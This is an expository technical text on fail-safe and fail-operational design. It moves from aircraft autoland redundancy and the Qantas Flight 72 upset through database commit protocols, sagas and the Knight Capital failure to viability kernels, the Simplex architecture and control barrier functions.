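European rules set different failure limits for fail-passive and fail-operational systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic landing below the decision height in up to one in a thousand approaches. Total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which older European guidance equates with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. After a first failure that removes its spare capacity, a fail-operational system must behave as a fail-passive one. According to the manual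 extract *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, the computers on some Airbus aircraft freeze the displayed landing capability below 200 feet, so a failure after that point does not change the displayed category.

### Take-off decision speed

Take-off also has a point of no return. Pilots who notice a fault early in the take-off run can brake and stay on the runway. V1, the decision speed, is the highest speed at which they can begin braking and still stop within the distance available. It must also be high enough that, if an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches it, the aircraft can still take off safely on the remaining power. Before each departure, crews calculate V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway's length and condition, the wind and the temperature.

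Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that slows at a steady 3 metres per second squared needs about 990 metres to stop from 150 knots and 1,130 metres from 160 knots, and reaching the higher speed also uses more runway. Above V1, pilots therefore continue the takeoff even if an engine fails or a fire warning sounds, and stop only if they believe the aircraft cannot fly. Manufacturers suppress most alarms during the fast part of the takeoff run because a minor warning could prompt a dangerous stop.

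Continuing is safer only because the aircraft can climb with one engine out. The alert height likewise depends on having a second autopilot channel.

### Detecting a fault and outvoting it

Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet above the ground and one of its radio altimeters reads 500. If the aircraft has only two altimeters, a computer comparing them can detect the disagreement but cannot tell which reading is wrong. It can only stop using both, which makes the system fail-passive.

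With three altimeters reading 200, 203 and 500, the computer can use the middle value and carry on. The Boeing 777 uses this method, called mid-value selection, for radio altitude (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). If a second altimeter then fails and its reading differs from the third's by more than a set amount, the 777's computers discard both readings.

Another method is the self-checking pair. Two channels perform the same calculation, and if their results differ by too much for too long, the pair cuts off its own output. A second pair, which checks itself in the same way, can then take over without a vote.

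| Arrangement | After one channel fails | After a second channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two compared channels | Stops | Already stopped |
| Three voting channels | Continues on two | Stops when the last two disagree |
| Two self-checking pairs | Continues on one pair | Continues only if the second failure is in the pair that has already stopped |
| Three self-checking pairs | Continues on two pairs | Continues on at least one pair |

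British manufacturers tried two approaches in the 1960s. The Trident's later, fully automatic landing system used three channels, and the VC10 used two self-monitoring autopilots. The FAA still lists both as typical arrangements for fail-operational landing.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If three channels fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

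10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

Regulators require the probability of a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They derived this limit from a record of about one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of those due to failed systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, so 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. *In-flight upset* (2011), an investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), sets out the full scale that applied to the Airbus A330. On that scale, a "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, had to be "extremely remote" or less likely.

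Three channels seem to beat the target by a factor of a thousand. But suppose that 1 per cent of a channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as overheating or a shared software error. The shared part is:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times worse than the target. A fourth channel would cut the independent part to 10⁻¹⁶ but leave the total at 10⁻⁶. These channels would meet the target only if shared causes accounted for fewer than one failure in 100,000.

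The flooded generators at Fukushima and Arkema were shared failures of this sort. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, because their pipes ran close together in the tail. Airworthiness rules therefore supplement probability calculations with a requirement that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it appears. Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours.

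### Different hardware and software

Separating the equipment protects against fire, floods and flying debris, but identical computers can still contain the same mistake. Designers reduce this risk by using different processors and having different teams write the software. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, reports two flights on which having a second type of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type, which came from a batch with a component that could not tolerate the specified temperature. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers.

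Dissimilar programs can still share faults, though. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People seem to find the same parts of a problem difficult. A mistake in the specification is worse, because every team that follows the specification will reproduce the mistake.

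A shared component can also undo the separation. Airbus once let its teams choose parts independently, but Traverse and colleagues explain that, with fewer suppliers, two teams may well pick the same part. The teams now agree in advance to choose different ones.

### Fly-by-wire on the Airbus A330 and Boeing 777

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the wing and tail surfaces. Concorde had an analogue version with a mechanical backup. The Airbus A320 brought digital control of all the main surfaces to airliners in 1988.

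The A330, which followed a few years later, has three primary computers and two simpler secondary ones. Each contains a command channel, which calculates how the surfaces should move, and a monitoring channel, which repeats the calculation. If the two results differ for too long, the computer stops performing the affected task and another takes over. The closely related A340-600 needs only one of the four computers that can control pitch. According to Traverse and colleagues, three would have met the safety targets, and Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could depart with one out of order.

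The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes. Each computer compares its command for an actuator with those of the other two and sends the middle value. Bartley describes the nine lanes as identical, but Boeing's Y. C. Yeh reported that the three lanes in each computer use different processors. An airline may fly the 777 for ten days with one lane out of order in each of two computers, or for one day with a whole computer out of order.

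Both aircraft have a series of control laws, the rules that turn a pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. As equipment fails, the computers switch to simpler laws that need fewer sensors.

| Level | Airbus A330 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Normal law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft or exceeding other limits | Normal mode resists the pilot near the limits, but the pilot can push through |
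| Reduced | Alternate law drops some of these protections, and warnings replace them | Secondary mode drops the protections |
| Minimum | Direct law moves the surfaces in proportion to the pilot's input | Direct mode bypasses the primary computers altogether |

The lower levels are fail-degraded in the scheme of Stolte and colleagues. The aircraft is harder to fly in them, but fewer things can go wrong. Pilots of the 777 can also select direct mode with a switch if they suspect the primary computers are the problem.

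### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight computers had worked as designed but had used false data.

The A330 has three units that measure quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too high. About two minutes before the upset, unit 1 began sending brief false values, probably because it was labelling the value of one measurement as another. It marked the false air data as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout.

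For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values, which would have removed the error. They treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right of the fuselage and could both be wrong, outvoting a correct reading from sensor 1 on the left. This had happened on a test flight in December 1991, and Airbus had redesigned the algorithm in response.

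The new algorithm averaged sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest they could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. The computers then accepted the next readings from both sensors without comparing them with the third. They also rejected any unit that disagreed for more than a second, but the spikes of false values were shorter than that.

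On Flight 72, one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended. The false reading of 50.6° and the true reading of 2.3° averaged about 26°. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall. One protective function moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 4°, and another moved them by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

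The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first upset.

The command and monitoring channels in each self-checking pair sampled the data at slightly different moments, so their answers diverged. The first computer detected the difference and handed control of the elevators to another, which ran the same algorithm and made the same error. After the second upset the aircraft dropped to alternate law. This removed a protection, one of the two functions that had pushed the nose down, so the ATSB considered further upsets of the same size unlikely.

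Airbus's safety analysis had calculated the probability of a false pitch-down command as below 10⁻⁹ per hour, based on two units giving wrong data simultaneously. Nobody had identified the sequence in which one unit could cause the command alone. Flight 72 was the only such event in 28 million flight hours, so the observed rate was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range allowed for a hazardous failure but well above Airbus's own target.

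Airbus removed the 1.2-second wait from the algorithm. Until that change was in place, it told pilots to switch off a unit that showed the warning signs. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew followed the procedure and there was no upset. The unit stopped sending air data but continued to send other data, so Airbus added a step to turn it off fully.

### Continuing a function or refusing to give a wrong one

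Traverse and colleagues distinguish two requirements for flight controls: the system must not send wrong commands, and it must remain available. These conflict because a stricter comparison between channels catches more errors but also shuts down healthy equipment more often. The 1.2-second wait was an attempt to satisfy both requirements. The computers ignored a suspicious value for as long as was safe, then had to accept some value as correct.

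Air France Flight 447, another A330, shows the danger of computers handing control to the pilots when sensor data are unreliable. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The computers received conflicting speeds and correctly stopped using them. They disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, a control mode that does not prevent a stall. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots, who did not understand what had happened, had pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

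One approach is to use computers that stop readily and to carry enough of them. If each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a self-checking pair stops at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, twice the rate of a single channel. The chance that two independent pairs both stop in the same hour is 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is too high for the catastrophic-failure target. With three pairs it is 8 × 10⁻¹², so shared causes become the main concern. EASA requires special precautions against redundant landing systems all disengaging together, since the monitoring can itself be the shared cause.

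The choice also depends on whether the aircraft can do without the function. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down based on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor. It did so repeatedly in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, but they would not be enough for basic pitch control, which has to continue in some form.

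Where a function must stay active, designers can limit the damage from a wrong command. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds. The computers rejected a unit after one second of disagreement, so the false data on Flight 72 could not have triggered that protection close to the ground. On the 777, Boeing let pilots overpower the protections, which guards against computer errors but also allows a pilot to exceed the limits by mistake.

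### Drones that lose their control link

A drone's pilot is on the ground, so if the radio link fails, there is nobody on board to take over and the pilot cannot send a stop command. Someone therefore has to choose the drone's response before the flight and store it on board.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover, or fly in a circle if the drone has fixed wings | The link is likely to return soon | The battery or fuel runs out |
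| Return to the launch point | The route is clear and there is enough energy for the trip | The drone hits an obstacle, meets a headwind or finds that its launch vehicle has moved |
| Land immediately | The ground below is empty | There is water, traffic or a crowd below |
| Cut the motors, with or without a parachute | The drone is leaving the area where it may fly | It falls on whatever is underneath |

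None of these is right in every situation, and many drones use them in sequence, waiting first and returning if the link does not recover. Short interruptions are common, so a drone that reacts to each one will keep abandoning its task, but if it waits too long it may not have enough battery left to get home.

American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to check the control link before take-off and to make sure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason, but they do not prescribe how the drone must respond. European product rules go further by requiring manufacturers of several classes of drone to provide a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight so as to reduce the effect on other people. Large drones that share airspace with airliners can transmit a dedicated transponder code, 7400,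 to alert air traffic controllers that the link is lost. Controllers then need to know the drone's stored route to keep other aircraft away from it.

The stored response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as programmed, and it flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control from another ground station.

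## Transactions and deployments stopped halfway, from the 1970s

A drone that loses its control link carries out a response stored on board before the flight. Database programmers have prepared for crashes in a similar way since the 1970s. Before a program changes a bank balance, for example, it records how to reverse or finish the change.

Suppose Ana has £500 in her account, Ben has £200, and Ana sends Ben £100. The bank's computer subtracts £100 from Ana's balance and then adds £100 to Ben's. If it crashes between the two steps, Ana has £400, Ben still has £200, and £100 has disappeared. The bank can accept the balances from before or after the transfer, but not the ones left by the crash.

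### Atomic transactions and the log

Programmers therefore group the two steps into a transaction. In Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981), a transaction either commits, and all its actions take effect, or aborts, and none do. This property is called atomicity. The effects of a committed transaction must also survive any later failure.

A log on disk lets a program undo or finish a transfer interrupted by a crash. For each change, the program records the name of the transaction, the account, the old value and the new value. When both changes are in the log, it adds a commit record. After a crash, a recovery program reads the log. If the commit record is missing, it restores the old balances of £500 and £200. If the record is there, it writes the new balances of £400 and £300, in case they had not reached the disk.

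The computer may crash again during recovery, so repeating a recovery step must do no harm. Setting Ana's balance to £500 twice is harmless, but adding £100 twice when she is owed it once leaves her balance £100 too high. Gray solves this by numbering the versions of each record, so that the recovery program can skip a change it has already made.

Unlike many industrial safety functions, this kind of recovery is used often. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) reported that about 97 per cent of transactions succeeded on an experimental IBM database. Most of the others failed because users typed something wrong or changed their minds. A system running one transaction per second therefore undid about two a minute, but restarted after a crash only a few times a month.

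A log cannot undo what Gray calls "real" actions, which nobody can reverse. His examples include dispensing cash and moving an aircraft's wing surfaces. The program has to postpone such actions until the transaction commits. If a cash machine paid out before checking the balance, it could not abort the transaction when the balance was too low.

### Two-phase commit, message by message

If Ana and Ben use different banks, each bank has its own log, so a single commit record no longer determines the outcome at both. Ana's bank might commit while Ben's aborts. The usual solution is two-phase commit, in which one computer, the coordinator, collects a vote from every participant before deciding whether to commit. Gray compares it to a wedding, where the minister asks both parties for their consent before pronouncing them married.

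Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986), in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, set out the messages and the log records that go with them. For the transfer, they are:

1. The coordinator sends each bank a "prepare" message.
2. A bank that can do its part writes a prepare record to disk and then votes yes. A bank that cannot writes an abort record, votes no and undoes its own work.
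3. If both banks vote yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its own disk. The transfer is now final, although neither bank has heard the result. If either bank votes no or fails to answer, the coordinator writes an abort record instead.
4. The coordinator sends its decision to the banks that are waiting for it.
5. Each bank records the decision on disk, acknowledges it, carries it out and unlocks the account.
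6. Once it has the acknowledgements, the coordinator writes an end record and can discard the transaction.

Each record must reach the disk before the matching message goes out. If Ben's bank voted yes and crashed before writing its prepare record, it would have no record of the vote when it restarted. It would then abort its part of the transfer, while Ana's bank might already have committed.

### The blocked participant

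Until it votes, a bank that loses contact with the coordinator can simply abort. After voting yes, it no longer has that option.

Suppose Ben's bank has voted yes and the coordinator stops responding. If Ben's bank commits, it may credit money that Ana's bank never debited, because Ana's bank may have voted no. If it aborts, the coordinator may already have told Ana's bank to commit, in which case the £100 is lost. Ben's bank could ask Ana's bank for the outcome, if that bank is running and knows it. But *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case in which the coordinator and one participant crash together. The crashed participant may have committed just before it failed, so the surviving participant has to wait until one of the two recovers.

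While Ben's bank waits, it must keep his account locked, because any other transaction that used the balance might rely on money that is not there. Waiting keeps the data consistent but delays everyone else who needs them. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a transaction left prepared for a long time keeps its locks and also interferes with the routine clean-up of storage. In extreme cases, this could cause the whole database to shut down as a safeguard.

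Mohan and colleagues gave operators a way to list blocked transactions and force them to commit or abort. If only the network link had failed, an operator could telephone the coordinator's site and ask for the decision. An operator who guessed wrong could leave part of the transaction committed and the rest aborted. The authors still considered blocking acceptable because they expected failures at the wrong moment to be rare and thought a more complicated protocol would slow every ordinary transaction.

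### Skeen's non-blocking protocol

Skeen wanted the surviving computers to finish a transaction without waiting for a failed one. He proved that a protocol can guarantee this only if it meets two conditions. A participant must never be in a state where others may have either committed or aborted, and no participant may commit while another is still unsure whether everyone voted yes. Two-phase commit breaks both conditions while a participant that has voted yes waits for the decision.

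His solution, now known as three-phase commit, adds a step. After collecting a yes from everyone, the coordinator sends a "prepare to commit" message and waits for acknowledgements before it sends the final "commit". If the coordinator fails, the survivors choose a backup, which decides from its own state:

- If the backup has received "prepare to commit", everyone must have voted yes, so it commits.
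- If it has not, nobody can have committed yet, so it aborts.

The backup brings all the survivors into its own state before announcing the decision, so that if it fails too, the next backup will reach the same decision.

The protocol works only if messages always get through between working computers and the network reliably detects and reports any computer that has failed. Suppose the coordinator crashes and the link between the banks breaks at the same time, when only Ana's bank has received "prepare to commit". Each bank concludes that the other has failed. Ana's bank then commits the transfer while Ben's aborts it, so the money disappears.

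In *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004), Gray and Lamport wrote that they knew of no earlier non-blocking protocol with a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. A standard textbook, for example, did not explain what a computer should do when two others both claim to be the coordinator. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as F + 1 of them are working and can communicate, so three coordinators can tolerate the loss of one, and five the loss of two. Any two majorities share at least one member, so separate groups cannot reach opposite decisions. If no majority can communicate, the protocol waits. With F = 0, it reduces to ordinary two-phase commit.

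Many systems keep two-phase commit and make each participant less likely to become unavailable. According to *Consus* (2016), a paper on distributed databases, Google's Spanner runs every participant as a group of replicas that use Paxos to agree. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes this arrangement as often preferable to three-phase commit. It resembles the approach of aircraft designers, who provide spares for systems that must not stop.

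### Sagas

Locks suit transactions that last a second or two, as was typical of the bank and airline systems that Gray described in 1981. He foresaw that they would not suit a travel agent, whose transaction might last for weeks. Large transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. Gray estimated that the frequency of deadlocks rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so transactions twice as large would deadlock 16 times as often.

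The travel agent also has no authority over the other companies' computers, and an airline is unlikely to let an outsider's computer lock its seats. *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) covers systems in which each database keeps complete control over the transactions that run on it.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each step commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensation for each step, C1 to Cn, a new action that offsets that step's effect. If the job stops after step j, there are two ways to recover.

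Backward recovery runs the compensations in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, then Cj, …, C2, C1

Forward recovery restarts the program from a checkpoint and continues with step j + 1. It needs no compensations if every remaining step eventually succeeds.

Compensation corrects an earlier action but does not erase it. Gray traces the idea to bookkeepers, who correct a wrong entry by adding a second one and leaving the first in place. A cancelled hotel booking may leave a fee, and a second email cannot make the recipient forget the first. A compensation can also fail. Gray suggested that, as a last resort, it might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

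Releasing the locks early means losing isolation, since other people can see and use the results of a step before the saga is complete. If Ana's transfer ran as a saga that credited Ben first, Ben could spend the £100 before the debit failed, and his account would be empty when the compensation ran. In a booking system, a saga may take the last seat on a flight and give it back ten minutes later. The records are then correct again, but in the meantime the airline has turned away another customer, who has gone elsewhere.

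### The pivot, and a trip stopped at each step

In the early 1990s, database researchers divided the steps of such jobs into three types. A compensatable step has an action that can offset it. A retriable step will succeed eventually if the program keeps trying. A pivot may fail however often the program retries it, and once it succeeds, no action can offset it.

A safe order puts the compensatable steps first, then a single pivot, then the retriable steps. The program can back out at any point before the pivot, but after it the program must continue, as an aircraft must continue its takeoff after V1. A second pivot would make the order unsafe, because it might fail when the first had already made backing out impossible.

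Suppose an agency's program books a trip for £600 in six steps. The flight is non-refundable, so buying it is the pivot.

| The program stops after | Type of step | What it leaves behind | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: reserve a hotel room | Compensatable | A room | Cancel the room |
| T2: reserve a car | Compensatable | A room and a car | Cancel the car, then the room |
| T3: place a hold on the customer's card | Compensatable | The same, plus £600 the customer cannot spend | Release the hold, then cancel the car and the room |
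| T4: buy the flight | Pivot | A ticket that the agency must pay for | Continue with T5 |
| T5: collect the £600 | Retriable | A paid trip, but no documents | Continue with T6 |
| T6: send the documents | Retriable | A complete trip | None |

The order matters because if the program bought the flight first and then found no hotel room, it would have a ticket it could not return. Collecting the £600 is retriable only because the customer's bank has already set the money aside. Without that hold, the money might be gone by the time the program tried to charge the card. Holds expire, often within days, so the program cannot retry forever.

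The worst moment to stop is during T4, after the program requests the ticket from the airline but before it receives an answer. Cancelling the hotel might leave the customer with a flight but no hotel, and repeating the request might buy a second ticket. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* raises the same problem for a user who sees an error, tries again and books every part of the trip twice. The standard precaution is to give each request a unique number, so that if the program repeats a request, the airline's computer recognises the number and returns the original ticket.

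Switching the program off before the pivot is not safe in itself, because the room stays booked and the hotel may charge for it. If the hotel automatically releases unpaid rooms at 6 p.m., the reservation ends without any action by the agency, which brings the booking closer to a passive safe state. Developers have since applied sagas to AI agents, where the same choice arises when someone halts an agent partway through a job.

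### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Engineers who install new software on running servers also use a form of backward recovery called a rollback, in which they restore the old version if the new one malfunctions. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, a rollback made a fault worse.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes an incomplete software update at Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was updating it for a new trading scheme that opened on 1 August. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

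The missed server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Each order carried a yes-or-no marker, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on, and the new code reused that flag.

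When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it did not register that the customers' orders were already complete. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders triggered it there as well.

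Trading continued for about 45 minutes. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares, an average of almost 1,500 trades per second. The firm eventually lost over $460 million.

The old version had been harmless for years because nothing activated Power Peg. By 1 August, incoming orders used the old flag with a new meaning, but in the old code that flag still activated Power Peg. Rolling back a program does not roll back the data and messages it will receive. The same problem arises when a new version has converted a database to a format that the old version cannot read. Disconnecting Knight's system from the market or finishing the installation on the eighth server would probably have stopped the faulty trading.

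Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. In process safety terms, the account had a trip point but no final element. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement of a 2010 rule on market access.

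### What a trading kill function cancels

European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The British text of the article, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The firm can then stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

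The European markets regulator, ESMA, explained the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). A single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any chosen group of them, but the firm does not need a single button connected to all its systems. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures for using such a button, to limit the risk of a disorderly market.

An unexecuted order is an offer that nobody has accepted, so cancelling it leaves the firm with no position from that order. Article 12 does not cover completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. A kill function used earlier would have made these positions smaller but would not have removed them.

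Open positions gain or lose value while the trading computers are off. If every share price had moved 1 per cent in the same direction, Knight would have gained or lost only about $3.5 million, because its gains and losses would have largely cancelled out. If the shares it held had fallen by 1 per cent and the shares it owed had risen by 1 per cent, it would have lost about $66 million.

Cancelling orders can even create a position. A firm may buy shares on one exchange and sell the same number on another to profit from a small difference in price. If the kill function acts after the purchase and before the sale, the firm is left holding the shares. It can compensate by selling them at whatever price it can then get, but it needs a trader and a working connection to the market to do so.

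## Safe sets and backup controllers, from the 1990s

With an aircraft in flight or a trading firm's open positions, the risk continues until somebody acts. For such processes, control engineers define safety as staying inside a set of states. A state belongs to the set if some available sequence of commands can keep the process out of danger forever from that point. The process can stay safe without ever coming to rest, as long as a controller keeps choosing suitable commands.

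### Invariant sets and the viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a process that has not failed may still be in a state from which failure is unavoidable. Checking at each moment that nothing has gone wrong yet is therefore not enough, and a controller has to avoid these states as well as failure itself.

Let x be the state of the process, meaning the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. X is the set of acceptable states, U is the set of commands the equipment can carry out, and f(x, u) is the state that follows when the controller gives command u in state x. A set S inside X is controlled invariant if:

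for every x in S, there is a u in U such that f(x, u) is in S

A controller that starts in S can stay there indefinitely by making such a choice at every step. The largest controlled invariant set in X is the viability kernel, which *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, defines in this way:

V = { x₀ in X : some commands u₀, u₁, u₂, … in U keep every later state in X }

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out the theory in a 1991 book, and researchers have since applied it beyond machines. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), for example, applies it to managing ecosystems. A passive safe state is the simplest case, a set containing a single state in which the process stays without any command.

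Engineers can rarely compute the whole kernel. Dividing the range of each variable into 100 steps and testing every combination takes 10,000 tests for two variables but 10¹⁶ for eight, the number of variables in a simplified model of a fighter jet. Engineers therefore usually use a smaller controlled invariant set. Any such set lies inside the kernel, so it is safe to use, but the controller will avoid some states that are also safe.

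### A car that can stop and an aircraft that cannot

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs:

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v² / (2a). At 50 metres the car is inside the set with 10 metres to spare. If it brakes fully, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so it stops 10 metres from the wall. At 30 metres the car is outside the set and will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking.

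A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so its safe behaviour is a circle. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the radius is:

R = V² / (g × tan φ) = 50² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 440 m

At 50 m/s and 30° of bank, each circle takes about 55 seconds and has a radius of about 440 metres. An aircraft flying straight at a mountainside must start its turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius.

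The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts. If the designer counts fuel as part of the state, every lap changes the state and the circle is no longer invariant. The safe set then consists of the states from which the aircraft can still reach a runway. If the aircraft has 50 kg of fuel, burns 1 kg a minute and needs 20 kg to land with a reserve, it can circle for 30 minutes before it reaches the edge of the set. Similarly, the AP1000 reactor's water supply limits its passive cooling to three days.

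### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a method, which became known as the Simplex architecture, for using a controller that nobody has proved safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early account of this line of work. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the method was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running.

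A Simplex system has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one controls the process. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the design as keeping the backup's safety while gaining the untrusted controller's features. The backup only has to keep the process safe, whereas the spare computers on an airliner have to do the whole job.

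Sorting a list is an easy case of the principle. A program can try a fast, unproven sorting method, check whether the output is in order, and use a slow, proven method if it is not. The original list is still available, so switching late only takes extra time. A physical process keeps changing while the untrusted controller makes a mistake, so the system has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover control.

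Suppose the car's switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels 2 metres before the next check and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The switch must hand over if the car is within about 43.2 metres of the wall. If it checked only once a second, the threshold would be about 74 metres.

The relevant set contains the states from which this particular backup can recover, and it may be much smaller than the viability kernel. A backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres, so the switch would have to intervene long before full braking was needed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies how this recoverable region is described as the main constraint on a good switching rule. The backup keeps interrupting unnecessarily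 if engineers draw the region too small, and takes over too late if they draw it too large.

The switch may also return control once the process is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Designers usually set a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it, since control may otherwise pass rapidly back and forth near the threshold.

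The untrusted controller can also be a person. Some F-16 fighters carry an automatic system to prevent collisions with the ground, a common result of pilots losing consciousness or becoming disoriented in hard manoeuvres. The system does not intervene until it predicts a collision, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Simplex suits learned controllers because the safety proof does not have to cover them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style arrangement on the grounds that realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

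### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the untrusted controller alone and then overrules it completely. A control barrier function restricts it gradually. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller may use only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets the process approach the edge, but more and more slowly as h shrinks. At the edge, h is zero, and the inequality prevents it from falling further.

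For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v² / (2a). Working through the inequality gives a limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ a × (α × h / v − 1)

With α at 1 per second and the car still travelling at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Hold its speed, or brake |
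| 50 m | 10 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A program called a safety filter applies the limit. It takes the command from the untrusted controller or human driver and passes on the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. When the system is well inside the safe set, that is usually the original command.

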